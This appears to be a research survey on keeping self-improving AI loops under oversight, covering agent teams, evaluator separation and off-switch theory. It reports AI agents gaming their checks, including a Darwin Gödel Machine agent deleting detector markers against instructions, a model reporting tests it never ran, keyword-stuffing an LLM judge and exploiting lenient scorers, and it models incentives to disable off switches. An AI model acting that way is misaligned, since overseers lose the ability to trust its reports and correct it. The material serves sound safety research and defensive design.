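| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault hidden in a program on purpose | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so the result for that game is less impressive than it looks. The estimates for all four games are even lower for models more than 400 points stronger.

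These are rough figures from simplified games. The researchers instructed the models to deceive, tested only single steps, and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent, but a deception that works on one overseer may work on the next if they share a blind spot. The faults hidden in programs were also simpler than real ones, and people could often spot them.

A chain also has to work every time a company uses it. Even if it succeeded 90 percent of the time, the chance of getting through seven new models without a failure would be only 48 percent.

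Later researchers have looked for firmer guarantees. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method for overseeing agents as they carry out a series of actions. The method combines cautious decision rules with conformal methods, which use past cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. Such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble the old ones, which is hard to ensure when the agent keeps changing. The paper also cites work on when repeated debate remains reliable even if a debater makes an argument too complicated for anyone to find its flaw.

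AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so overseers may also have less information in future.

### When every agent leaves safety to the others

Adding agents can make a system less safe if none of them takes responsibility for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

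No program could both catch enough sepsis cases and stay within budget. There were 28 cases among the 100 test patients, so a program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. With the others at $500 each, the average cost per patient was at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between missing more cases and exceeding the budget.

Programs written by teams of agents left more sepsis patients untreated than programs written by single agents. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and 1 and 5 points lower with two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from a team's results on a different task.

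Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders at emergencies. Each programmer on a team worked on one part, and often nobody ran the finished program on real data. When an agent on a team noticed missed cases, it was less likely to fix them than an agent working alone. Averaged over five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points. They observed these behaviours instead of assigning them at random, so the adjustment can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

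Reviews by separate reviewers, the other programmers or the manager did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help either.

The researchers had more success with two other changes. They had the manager name one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. They also had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows average gains in the safety score over an ordinary team. For the sepsis task, the score is the share of cases caught, and for the news task it is the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation.

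| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Safety document | +15.2 points | +5.3 points |
| Safety lead | +26.4 points | +1.5 points |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 points | +8.5 points |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |

Naming a safety lead was enough to close the average gap on the sepsis task, but it made almost no difference by itself on the news task, where testing, noticing and fixing explained only 16 percent of the gap between teams and single agents. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable arrangement across both tasks. A similar combination worked best with Claude Opus 4.1 in a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals. The researchers tested only Claude models, so it is unclear how well this works with others.

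The safety lead could rewrite other agents' work as well as veto it, and it alone was responsible for finding out whether the finished system was safe. If the company in the running example replaced its nightly gate with a team of reviewing agents, it could have one of them run the edited agent on real work and give that reviewer the authority to reject the edit. The others could still object, but the company would know which agent was responsible for checking the result.

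## What happens when a loop can change the check that judges it?

If a loop can change the check that judges it, a rising score no longer shows that the system is getting better. In one experiment, agents wrote both game-playing programs and the tests for them. All 35 finished programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, but 15 played worse than random. Designers therefore try to prevent the loop from changing the check, which is much harder when the check itself needs improving.

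A check can lose its meaning in three ways, and each calls for a different defence:

| What the proposer does | With the nightly gate | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fits its edits to what the check measures | Drafts edits that help on the 200 tasks and hurt elsewhere | Broader tasks that the proposer can't see |
| Writes the tests | Adds easy tasks to the 200 | Tests from outside the loop |
| Alters the evaluator or its records | Edits the scoring script, or stops logging failures | No write access to the evaluator or the evidence it uses |

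The running example's edit about tests belongs in the first row, because the gate worked as designed. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a similar case from several months of running improvement loops on contract review and code-quality ratings. A language model judged whether an agent's explanations of contract problems matched those of human reviewers. The judge favoured explanations that contained certain keywords, and the proposer told the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of these keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80 percent, but the agent got no better at finding problems.

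### A perfect score from a disabled detector

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, chooses a feature to add and edits its own code. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The language model's weights never change, and the agents can't modify the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

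In a side experiment, *Darwin Gödel Machine* gave the system a different goal, which was to produce agents that didn't pretend to use tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the agents, sometimes did this when its input grew very long. In one log, it wrote out a command to run six tests and a report that all six had passed, but it had never run them.

To detect invented tool use, the agent's code added markers to the record of every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model had imitated a tool call. Agents could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks, for avoiding imitated calls and using real tools throughout.

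After 150 rounds, the second-best agent scored 1.67 points through legitimate changes in its lineage, such as deleting invented tool output from the text. The best agent scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that added the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer catch them.

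The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. They give no rates, so it is unclear how much hiding the code helped. The agents could still game the detector by editing the code that produced its evidence. They may also have learned where to look from the instruction about the markers.

A better design would have had software outside the agent record the tool calls. Ganesan's *Infinity Machine* does this. Its kernel, the part the agent can't write to, keeps its own log of tool calls and never relies on the agent's account of what it ran.

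### Agents that write their own tests

The experiment with game-playing programs comes from *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Seven language models each worked on five Atari games. Every run began with a weak program for playing the game and a few tests, and the model could rewrite both the program and the tests in each of ten rounds. The researchers then evaluated the final program on 30 complete games under conditions the model never saw, such as a chance that the game would repeat the previous move.

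GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in all five games. Its Pong program lost every point, and its program for Seaquest, a submarine game, scored zero, compared with an average of 68 for random play. Models failed in two ways, neither of which requires an intention to cheat. Some never found a good strategy because their tests were already passing. Others found one but later overwrote it, and their tests changed to match the new program's mistakes.

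Guo and colleagues tried two restrictions on the tests in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks. One allowed only changes that made the tests stricter, which does not fix a test that checks the wrong conditions. The other required each program to beat a trivial program. With either restriction, four of six models ended up with worse programs than with no restriction.

Their remedy, SEAL, leaves the agent its own tests but takes away their power to approve a change. A fixed, hidden audit plays the game with the incumbent and the candidate. If the incumbent scores *b* and the candidate scores *c*, SEAL accepts the candidate when

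c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|)

where δ and ρ set how large a loss to tolerate. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the change. After a rejection, both the old program and the old tests stay in place.

The table shows average Breakout scores over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and a human player 30.5.

| Model | Self-score, no protection | Real score, no protection | Real score, SEAL | Real score, SEAL with audit scores revealed |
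|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.94 | 9.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.91 | 7.9 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.77 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.99 | 19.1 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.00 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Revealing the audit's scores never helped and usually hurt, probably because the scores gave the agent a new target. But each model had only three runs, and Doubao's results with SEAL varied by about 26 points in either direction.

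The models in the table didn't all get the same number of attempts in each condition. When Guo and colleagues equalised the number of proposals for four of the models, the average score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that ran the agent's own tests, and kept the old version if they failed, scored 13.9. In that comparison, most of the benefit came from being able to keep the old version, and the hidden audit added less.

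Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to destroy strategies they have found, while stronger ones are more stable but still misjudge the real conditions. The second half of this claim has better support than the first. In the comparison with equal proposals, GPT-5.5 without protection finished 9.5 points below its best program, a larger drop than DeepSeek's 5.8. Switching to a better model may therefore not remove the problem.

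SEAL can also be wrong. In one long run, it accepted a program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 although its real score had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the worse program stayed in place. A gate also cannot supply good ideas. Two of the four models tested on Pong with SEAL still lost every point.

A short argument shows why some outside evidence is necessary. Suppose a gate uses only evidence that the agent can produce, such as its test results. Let α be the gate's false-rejection rate and β its false-acceptance rate, so it accepts good changes with probability 1 − α and bad ones with probability β. The gap between these probabilities can't exceed *TV*, the largest difference in how often any particular evidence appears with good and with bad changes. Therefore:

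α + β ≥ 1 − TV

If *TV* is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80 percent, so at least one is 40 percent or more. When an agent's tests nearly always pass whether its program is good or bad, *TV* is close to zero and the gate does little better than chance.

### Separating proposing from approving

In Wahi's system, PROCTOR, no component can both propose a change and apply it. One language model diagnoses failures, a second drafts an edit and a third reviews the draft. A coordinating agent has all the tools, and it applies an edit only if the edit passes mechanical checks and then the review. The mechanical checks limit the size of the edit, search it for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output format still works. The reviewing model can't approve an edit that fails a mechanical check.

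Over roughly 50 rounds, PROCTOR blocked or reversed 13 changes. In six of those cases the reviewing model had approved an edit that then lowered the agent's score, once from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. These drops showed up only when the system ran the tests again, so a second model's approval, while useful, can't replace measuring the result.

A proposer can also change an edit after a programmer has approved it. *L3M* (2026), which presents software for running self-extending agents, ties a person's approval of certain files to a hash, a short code computed from the exact text the person read. Any later edit changes the hash and so cancels the approval.

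A proposer could also try to change the approval rules in its own favour. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a design for long-lived agents, requires every change of permissions to be judged under the rules in force before the change. If the proposer in the running example drafts an edit that gives it the right to approve edits, it can't use that right to approve this one.

Separating a loop from the check that judges it doesn't have to make the loop less productive. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, studied loops in which coding agents search for better programs. Giving the agent freedom in how it wrote the programs improved the results. When the agent also directed the search, the score fell and the cost rose, and when it had access to the judging, the score became inflated. Their system, EvoTrias, assigns writing programs, directing the search and judging the results to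 separate parts, and blocks the coding agent from reading the evaluator. It set new records on several benchmarks, and its token costs were about 64 percent lower than those of a rival system with four agents that directed their own search.

### A change language with no term for the judge

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a system that keeps proposals from changing the evaluator by restricting what they can express. The proposer of policy changes fills in a structured form that can set a threshold or block a category of action. The form has no field for changing the evaluator, so even a proposer under an attacker's control can't submit such a change. A gate that instead searched every edit for attempts to alter the evaluator might miss one.

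The system lets a change that makes the policy stricter go live automatically if it passes the tests, but a change that makes the policy looser always needs a person's approval. A program determines which kind of change it is by comparing the old and new rules, whatever the proposer claims. The system also closes any proposal whose predicted effect doesn't match the measured one. In a demonstration, after a series of near misses, the system began notifying somebody at a risk score of 0.59 instead of 0.80. This made the policy stricter, so nobody had to approve it.

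Letting stricter rules take effect at once while looser ones wait for an engineer's approval works well for thresholds, because a lower number is always stricter. It is much harder to apply to an instruction file, since no program can reliably tell whether a rewritten sentence is stricter than the old one. If the proposer could only switch approved instructions on and off, the company could mark in advance which ones are safeguards. Even then, false rejections will tend to accumulate if the engineer is too busy to review the looser rules promptly.

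For changes to the system's abilities, Soni uses a separate gate that the proposer can't edit. The gate accepts a change only after a verified gain on fresh tests, and it ignores the model's confidence. A program checked the gate's rules against all 72 combinations of inputs in a simplified model. The program also caught five deliberately broken versions of the rules, which is good evidence that it can detect faults. With a real model, the gate let accuracy rise from 20 to 70 percent and rejected a candidate that had only become more confident.

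Soni acknowledges that the exhaustive check covers a small model of the rules, which may differ from the running software. Soni also acknowledges that all the results come from Soni's own tests and that nobody outside the project has confirmed them.

### Scoring in a separate sandbox

An agent that shares a workspace with its evaluator may find the answers. In Wahi's early runs, agents could read files left over from previous evaluations, including the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in a contract test. In a clean workspace without tools, the same agent passed 68.1 percent.

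The problem became clear when the agents passed a faulty case. Its answer key required them to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract would produce. Wahi now plants such cases and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. An agent could defeat this by deliberately failing the planted case, though Wahi hasn't observed that.

The *Infinity Machine* separates agents from scoring. Before testing an edit to the system itself, the kernel confirms that every protected file is byte-for-byte identical to the original. It scores research solutions in a fresh sandbox that the agent has never used. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a loop with three parts. One part can change only the training data, another only the harness and the third only the model. The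 evaluator is separate from all three, so none of them can change it.

The *Infinity Machine*'s rule that a person must review any gain above 0.3 can catch crude exploits. If Wahi's loop had used this rule, a person would have had to review the jump from 23.1 to 80 percent. But the rule can't catch an exploit that brings a small gain, so a proposer could make several such edits without ever triggering a review.

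None of these barriers fixes a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing. Even the *Infinity Machine*'s hidden tests had two exploitable verifiers, and Ganesan reports four cases in which agents took advantage of lenient scoring. In one, the task was to build the smallest neural network that could add numbers. An agent got the parameter count down to one in two and a half minutes by rewriting four other parameters as constants in the code, where the scorer didn't count them. In another, agents searched telescope data for the dips in starlight that planets cause. One agent noticed that the scorer put no limit on credit for doubtful one-off dips and submitted 240 of them.

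In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their own notes or reports before Ganesan found it in the scores. Reading those notes is an easy additional check, but it works only as long as agents write down what they are doing.

### When the evaluator itself needs improving

Freezing the evaluator permanently isn't a complete solution. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, point out that a fixed but biased evaluator keeps favouring the same bad changes. But if the evaluator changes, as Pu and colleagues note, a higher score may reflect a change in what the loop measures.

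Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, offer the most developed answer. In one experiment, their system improves a coding agent and a code reviewer together:

1. For a fixed period, one reviewer stays frozen and grades every version of the coding agent, so all of them face the same standard.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops new reviewers and scores them on an anchor, a fixed set of code changes whose acceptance or rejection is already known.
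3. At the end of the period, the reviewer with the best score on the anchor takes over. The old one stays if there is a tie.
4. The system erases every grade that depended on the replaced reviewer, because grades from two reviewers aren't comparable.

The resulting coding agent solved 82.1 percent of held-out tasks, compared with 75 percent for one from a loop with fixed evaluation. Both loops also used the benchmark's own tests, so the result shows that an improving reviewer is useful alongside tests, but not that it can replace them. In a similar experiment on writing scientific papers, where no such tests exist, the acceptance rate rose from 21.8 to 40.5 percent. But AI reviewers decided which papers to accept, and they may miss the same flaws as the reviewer that guided the search.

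The anchor limits how much worse a new reviewer can be than the one it replaces. If each reviewer's measured score is within η of its true score on the anchor, the new reviewer is at most 2η worse. With an error of up to 3 points, a reviewer whose true score is 80 might score 77, and one whose true score is 74.5 might score 77.5 and replace it. Without an anchor there is no such limit, because only the loop itself could judge the new reviewer.

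Other designs keep something fixed too. *VeriEvolve* (2026) observes that earlier systems whose evaluators improve still validate those evaluators against an external benchmark, a formal verifier, known answers or human judgment. Its own system also relies on a benchmark's verifier. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), the evaluator's instructions and scoring guides can change, but the acceptance rules and permissions can't.

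Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed anchor may limit how good the evaluator can become. Once a reviewer judges every example in the anchor correctly, the anchor can't identify a better one. They therefore also give new reviewers credit for rejecting work that the previous reviewer accepted. In the experiment on papers, this produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and AI authors. But some of the work the previous reviewer accepted may have been good, so giving this credit too much weight could simply produce harsher reviewers. The system limits this risk by continuing to score reviewers on the labelled examples.

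An anchor can also be wrong, and then the loop will learn the mistake. In one of Wahi's suites, a software bug had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the loop counted the report as an error, and the proposer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

Correcting a flawed check later may not undo the damage. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some benchmark tasks used certificates that fail normal security validation for web connections. The loop added an instruction to skip validation. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark.

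Accurate human ratings don't help if the software that compares them with the evaluator's output is faulty. Wahi's team used a loop to bring an AI evaluator's ratings of code closer to people's. The part of the loop that proposes changes replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder, which made the evaluator's answers unreadable. The software recorded a 3 out of 5 whenever it couldn't read an answer. Because 3 was closer to the average human rating than the evaluator's earlier scores had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The loop therefore selected the placeholder, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

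Reliable anchors are also hard to obtain. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 code directories in Wahi's benchmark, and a model tuned to agree with them rated the rest. Wahi concedes that this puts an AI judge in the position the paper warns against.

For tasks with no known answers, *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) instead uses pairs made of a response and a copy with one desirable property removed. A new verifier can replace the current one only if it meets set criteria on these pairs. The method can test only for properties that a person or model has identified and removed.

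The *Infinity Machine* goes further and lets an agent write the verifier for a new research problem. Three checks replace a person's approval: the verifier is tested on cases with known results, a second agent tries to fool it, and a third agent checks the final answer without seeing the verifier. In three runs, these checks caught one task based on an outdated record. In another run, the verifier gave worse answers higher scores. The checks missed this because they tested whether it accepted valid answers, but not whether it ranked better ones higher.

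Gong and colleagues suggest scoring the same candidates with the old and new evaluators, which separates a change in the standard from a change in the system. Before replacing its nightly gate, the company in the running example could run the old and new gates on the last 100 edits and have a programmer read only the edits on which they disagree. The programmer could reject the new gate if it had started accepting edits like the one about tests.

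## When does a system have reason to accept being stopped?

A system has reason to accept being stopped when its own objective favours letting an overseer decide. This depends mainly on whether the overseer is less likely to be wrong than the system. Incentives matter because a capable agent may find a way around a veto that it has reason to avoid. Even without a fear of death, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once somebody has switched it off.

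### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the choice as a game between a robot and a person. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0), because a person who makes no mistakes allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot therefore does best by waiting and leaving its off switch enabled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a person,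 waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

If the person makes the wrong decision at a rate of *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. The reason to wait disappears when *e* reaches 0.4, and it disappears sooner if the robot is more certain:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Error rate at which the reason to wait disappears |
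|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In every row, the limit equals the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is certain has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. This isn't always a flaw. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

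If the person blocks a share *r* of good actions and allows a share *m* of bad ones, waiting is worth 6 − 6*r* − 4*m*. Waiting for a person who approves everything is worth 2, the same as acting at once, so only false rejections can make waiting worse than acting. The robot still has a reason to wait for an overseer who misses 86 percent of bad actions, as the testers in Anthropic's August experiment did, if the overseer blocks fewer than about 9 percent of good ones.

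*The Off-Switch Game* assumes a milder form of human error, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The person allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 5, the person errs on 12 percent of decisions worth 10 points and 45 percent of decisions worth 1 point. Anthropic's testers don't fit this pattern well, since they approved commands that were clearly dangerous.

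In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the information it actually lacked. A robot with too much uncertainty can't identify which action is worth proposing, and this reduces its usefulness more when it has more options. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible.

In the running example, if the proposer's objective is the score on the 200 tasks, it can be almost sure that the edit about tests is good, because the edit raises that score. A programmer's objection then gives it no reason to reconsider. The argument for waiting applies only if the proposer treats the score as imperfect evidence of what the company wants.

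### Errors that the uncertainty doesn't cover

A system can be uncertain and still leave out the possibility that matters. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example with a programming mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general approach behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns what a person values from the person's behaviour.)

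The system can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In one system out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the system values the bad outcome at +54. The faulty system is unsure whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In 5 percent of all cases this causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other cases earn at most 2 each, which is too little to make up for this.

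An off switch that the system can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates no benefit in obeying it. Carey considers a system that must obey a stop command whatever it calculates. The person can then recommend the safe action and order a stop if the system takes the risky one. This approach earns 0.9 on average, but it works only if the system can't avoid the situation in which the command takes effect.

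Rewarding the system for stopping creates new problems. If the reward is large, working systems also stop and produce nothing. If it exactly matches the reward the system expected from continuing, even a trivial advantage, such as another use for the switch's parts, can be enough to make the system avoid the switch. Carey recommends a small module that can override everything else and is simple enough to verify. The rest of the system should also have a slight incentive to keep the module. The simple controller in the Simplex architecture is based on similar reasoning.

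*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes an approach to corrigibility, the researchers' term for accepting correction and shutdown, that does not require the system to be uncertain. It proves that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all five of the standard requirements for corrigibility in every setting it considers. It therefore gives safety its own rewards and ranks them above the task reward, so that no amount of task reward could outweigh a stop command. The designers still have to specify the safety rewards correctly.

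Even when a system's uncertainty about what a person wants is correct, it may gain very little by asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that may book a hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because there is a 90 percent chance that Alice will accept, and the bookings she accepts are worth 45 on average. If the assistant has more than about a 1.2 percent chance of mishearing her answer, it does better not to ask.

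Neth also doubts that every system would value the information. Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst case, and a system that follows such a rule may avoid evidence that could mislead it. More basically, Neth notes that nothing in current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. The game is therefore a better guide to what designers should aim for than to how a particular coding agent will behave.

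Other models also make deference conditional. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if people sometimes err, the system will disable its off-switch unless it is uncertain about what they want. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, such a system shuts down when it should. Two of them are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what the person has observed. This last condition may not hold when an engineer stops a run because of a customer's phone call, since the system may not know about the call.

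### What happens when the system has learned enough

As a system learns what people want, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to them. It might also resist being stopped now so that it can finish learning and act later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their model, in which the system learns only from the person's decision about the switch.

In the first example, suppose the system could study the person and then reach a verdict that is wrong 5 percent of the time. Acting on that verdict would be worth 5.5, while deferring to a person who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 5. If the system really has learned what the person values, bypassing the switch is better for the person too. If its learning method can't arrive at the right answer, the system becomes confident in a wrong one and stops deferring to the person.

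Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the second case with a system that fills the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. While it doesn't know the colour, it has some reason to consult people. But it can ask, learn that the answer is red, and carry on. It won't discover that people don't want the paperclips by learning about colours.

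The article reports an exchange between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell argues that a method for learning values is real progress, just as a correct procedure for finding square roots is better than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. He also says the system would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in that paper. Yudkowsky accepts that a learning rule is probably much simpler than a full description of human values. But he objects that if the rule learns the wrong values, learning them from people doesn't make the system any easier to stop.

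They also disagree about whether anyone could build such a system. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody knows how to put this kind of uncertainty into a model through ordinary training. Russell replies that this is true only of deep learning, which future systems may combine with methods that are easier to program.

Yudkowsky seems right that uncertainty can't replace a correct way of learning values, but a company may still find uncertainty useful for narrow decisions. For example, a proposer can't determine by reasoning longer whether an edit will cause bugs next month, while a programmer may already know.

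### How interruptions can distort what a system learns

A system can also learn to avoid interruptions without calculating that it should. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator then shuts the robot down and carries it inside to protect it. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns from the interruptions to stay indoors and sort.

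Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it ends up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether a learner does this depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two well-known algorithms both add the immediate reward to an estimate of what comes next:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next, even if the operator forces the robot to do something else.
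- Sarsa uses the value of the action that the robot actually takes next, so a forced action lowers the estimate.

Suppose a robot's route earns 1 point per step but passes through a place where the operator interrupts the robot at least half the time. A detour earns 0.9 per step and avoids that place. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the route is worth 2 without interruptions and at most 1.75 with them, while the detour is worth 1.8. Q-learning eventually learns the route's value without interruptions and takes the route, whereas Sarsa learns its value with interruptions and takes the detour.

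Sarsa can be repaired with a small change, which is to update its estimate during an interruption with an action the robot would have chosen itself, instead of the one the operator imposed. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa are both safely interruptible. The proof requires that the environment is finite, that the robot can get from any state to any other, and that it keeps trying every action. Interruptions therefore can't be certain from the start, because the robot would then never explore the states they keep it from reaching.

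The result assumes that the reward is correct, so it doesn't cover an operator who interrupts because the system has the wrong goal. It also doesn't prepare a system for planned stops, such as maintenance at 2 a.m., when the system should save its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the property extends to policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Engineers usually train language models with such methods.

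In the off-switch game, a stop is evidence that the action was bad, and the system should learn from it. A safely interruptible robot, by contrast, does not learn from the stop, so it goes back out into the rain. Designers need to decide which response they want for each kind of stop.

The proposer in the running example faces this problem every night when it reads the day's sessions. If an engineer halts some of them for server maintenance, those sessions look like failures, and the proposer may change the instructions to avoid whatever the agent was doing. But if the action check stops a session because the agent tried to delete a database, the proposer should learn from it. It would be better to label each stop with its cause than to delete all the interrupted sessions from the log, which Orseau and Armstrong warn can introduce a bias of its own.

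### The oversight game

In the off-switch game, the person examines every proposal that the robot submits. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) makes this examination optional. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee the agent. The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees. In the other three combinations, the agent's planned action goes ahead. The person therefore can't veto the actions of an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this design deliberately to study the agent's incentives.

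They give a condition under which more autonomy for the agent doesn't harm the person. It applies when each side's value consists of a shared part and a private part:

agent's value = Φ + *A*

person's value = Φ + *H*

Here Φ is the shared part. *A* depends only on the person's behaviour, and *H* only on the agent's. If the agent switches from asking to acting in some situation, *A* stays the same, so any gain to the agent comes from Φ. The person receives the same gain plus any change in *H*, so the person can't lose as long as *H* doesn't fall when the agent asks less often.

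Suppose the agent gains 3 points by no longer asking. If answering took half a point's worth of the person's attention, the person gains 3.5. But the questions might also have been useful. For example, an engineer might have learned from them that the agent's instructions had gone wrong. If the questions were worth 4 points after subtracting the attention they took, *H* falls by 4 and the person loses 1. This could easily happen with improvement loops, because an engineer who stops seeing proposals also stops learning what the loop is doing.

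Designers can meet the condition by giving both sides the same reward. Overman and Bayati use one that penalises questions, oversight and unsafe actions. The guarantee is then true by definition, since whatever benefits one side benefits the other. The hard part is then writing the right reward.

Small differences in interests can weaken the guarantee considerably. If each side's reward differs from a shared one by up to κ at each step, the person may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. In one experiment, γ was 0.99, and the penalty was 0.1 points for asking a question and 50 for stepping into lava. With that γ, a κ of 0.1 would allow a loss of up to 40 points. This is a worst case, though, and the agent still learned to avoid all the lava when the two sides had different penalties.

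In that experiment, an agent had learned a route across a grid before the researchers put lava on it. The overseer was a program that could recognise a safe move but had no information about the route. After training, the agent reached its goal without touching lava, and the agent and the overseer each intervened on about 28 percent of steps.

A second experiment used 144 office and household tasks with unclear instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask its overseer at 99.4 percent of risky steps and 3.9 percent of safe ones. A language model played the human overseer, and oversight always prevented the violation when the agent asked. The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but it doesn't test whether an agent will keep asking an overseer who makes mistakes.

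### When the overseer is another loop

An automated overseer has whatever objective its engineers gave it, which may differ from the company's interests. A reviewing loop that loses points for every bad action it allows, but none for the good ones it blocks, will learn to block almost everything. In the first example, if the loop blocks every bad action and more than two-thirds of the good ones, waiting for its decision is worth less than 2. An agent that cares only about the company's interests then has a reason to bypass it.

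A reviewer rewarded for speed may approve everything. The agent then has no reason to avoid review, but the reviewer's approval doesn't protect anyone. To give an agent a reason to accept vetoes, the reviewer's objective should penalize false rejections as well as false acceptances. An agent may also have learned to defer to an earlier version of the reviewer, which is another reason to measure both kinds of error again after the reviewer changes.

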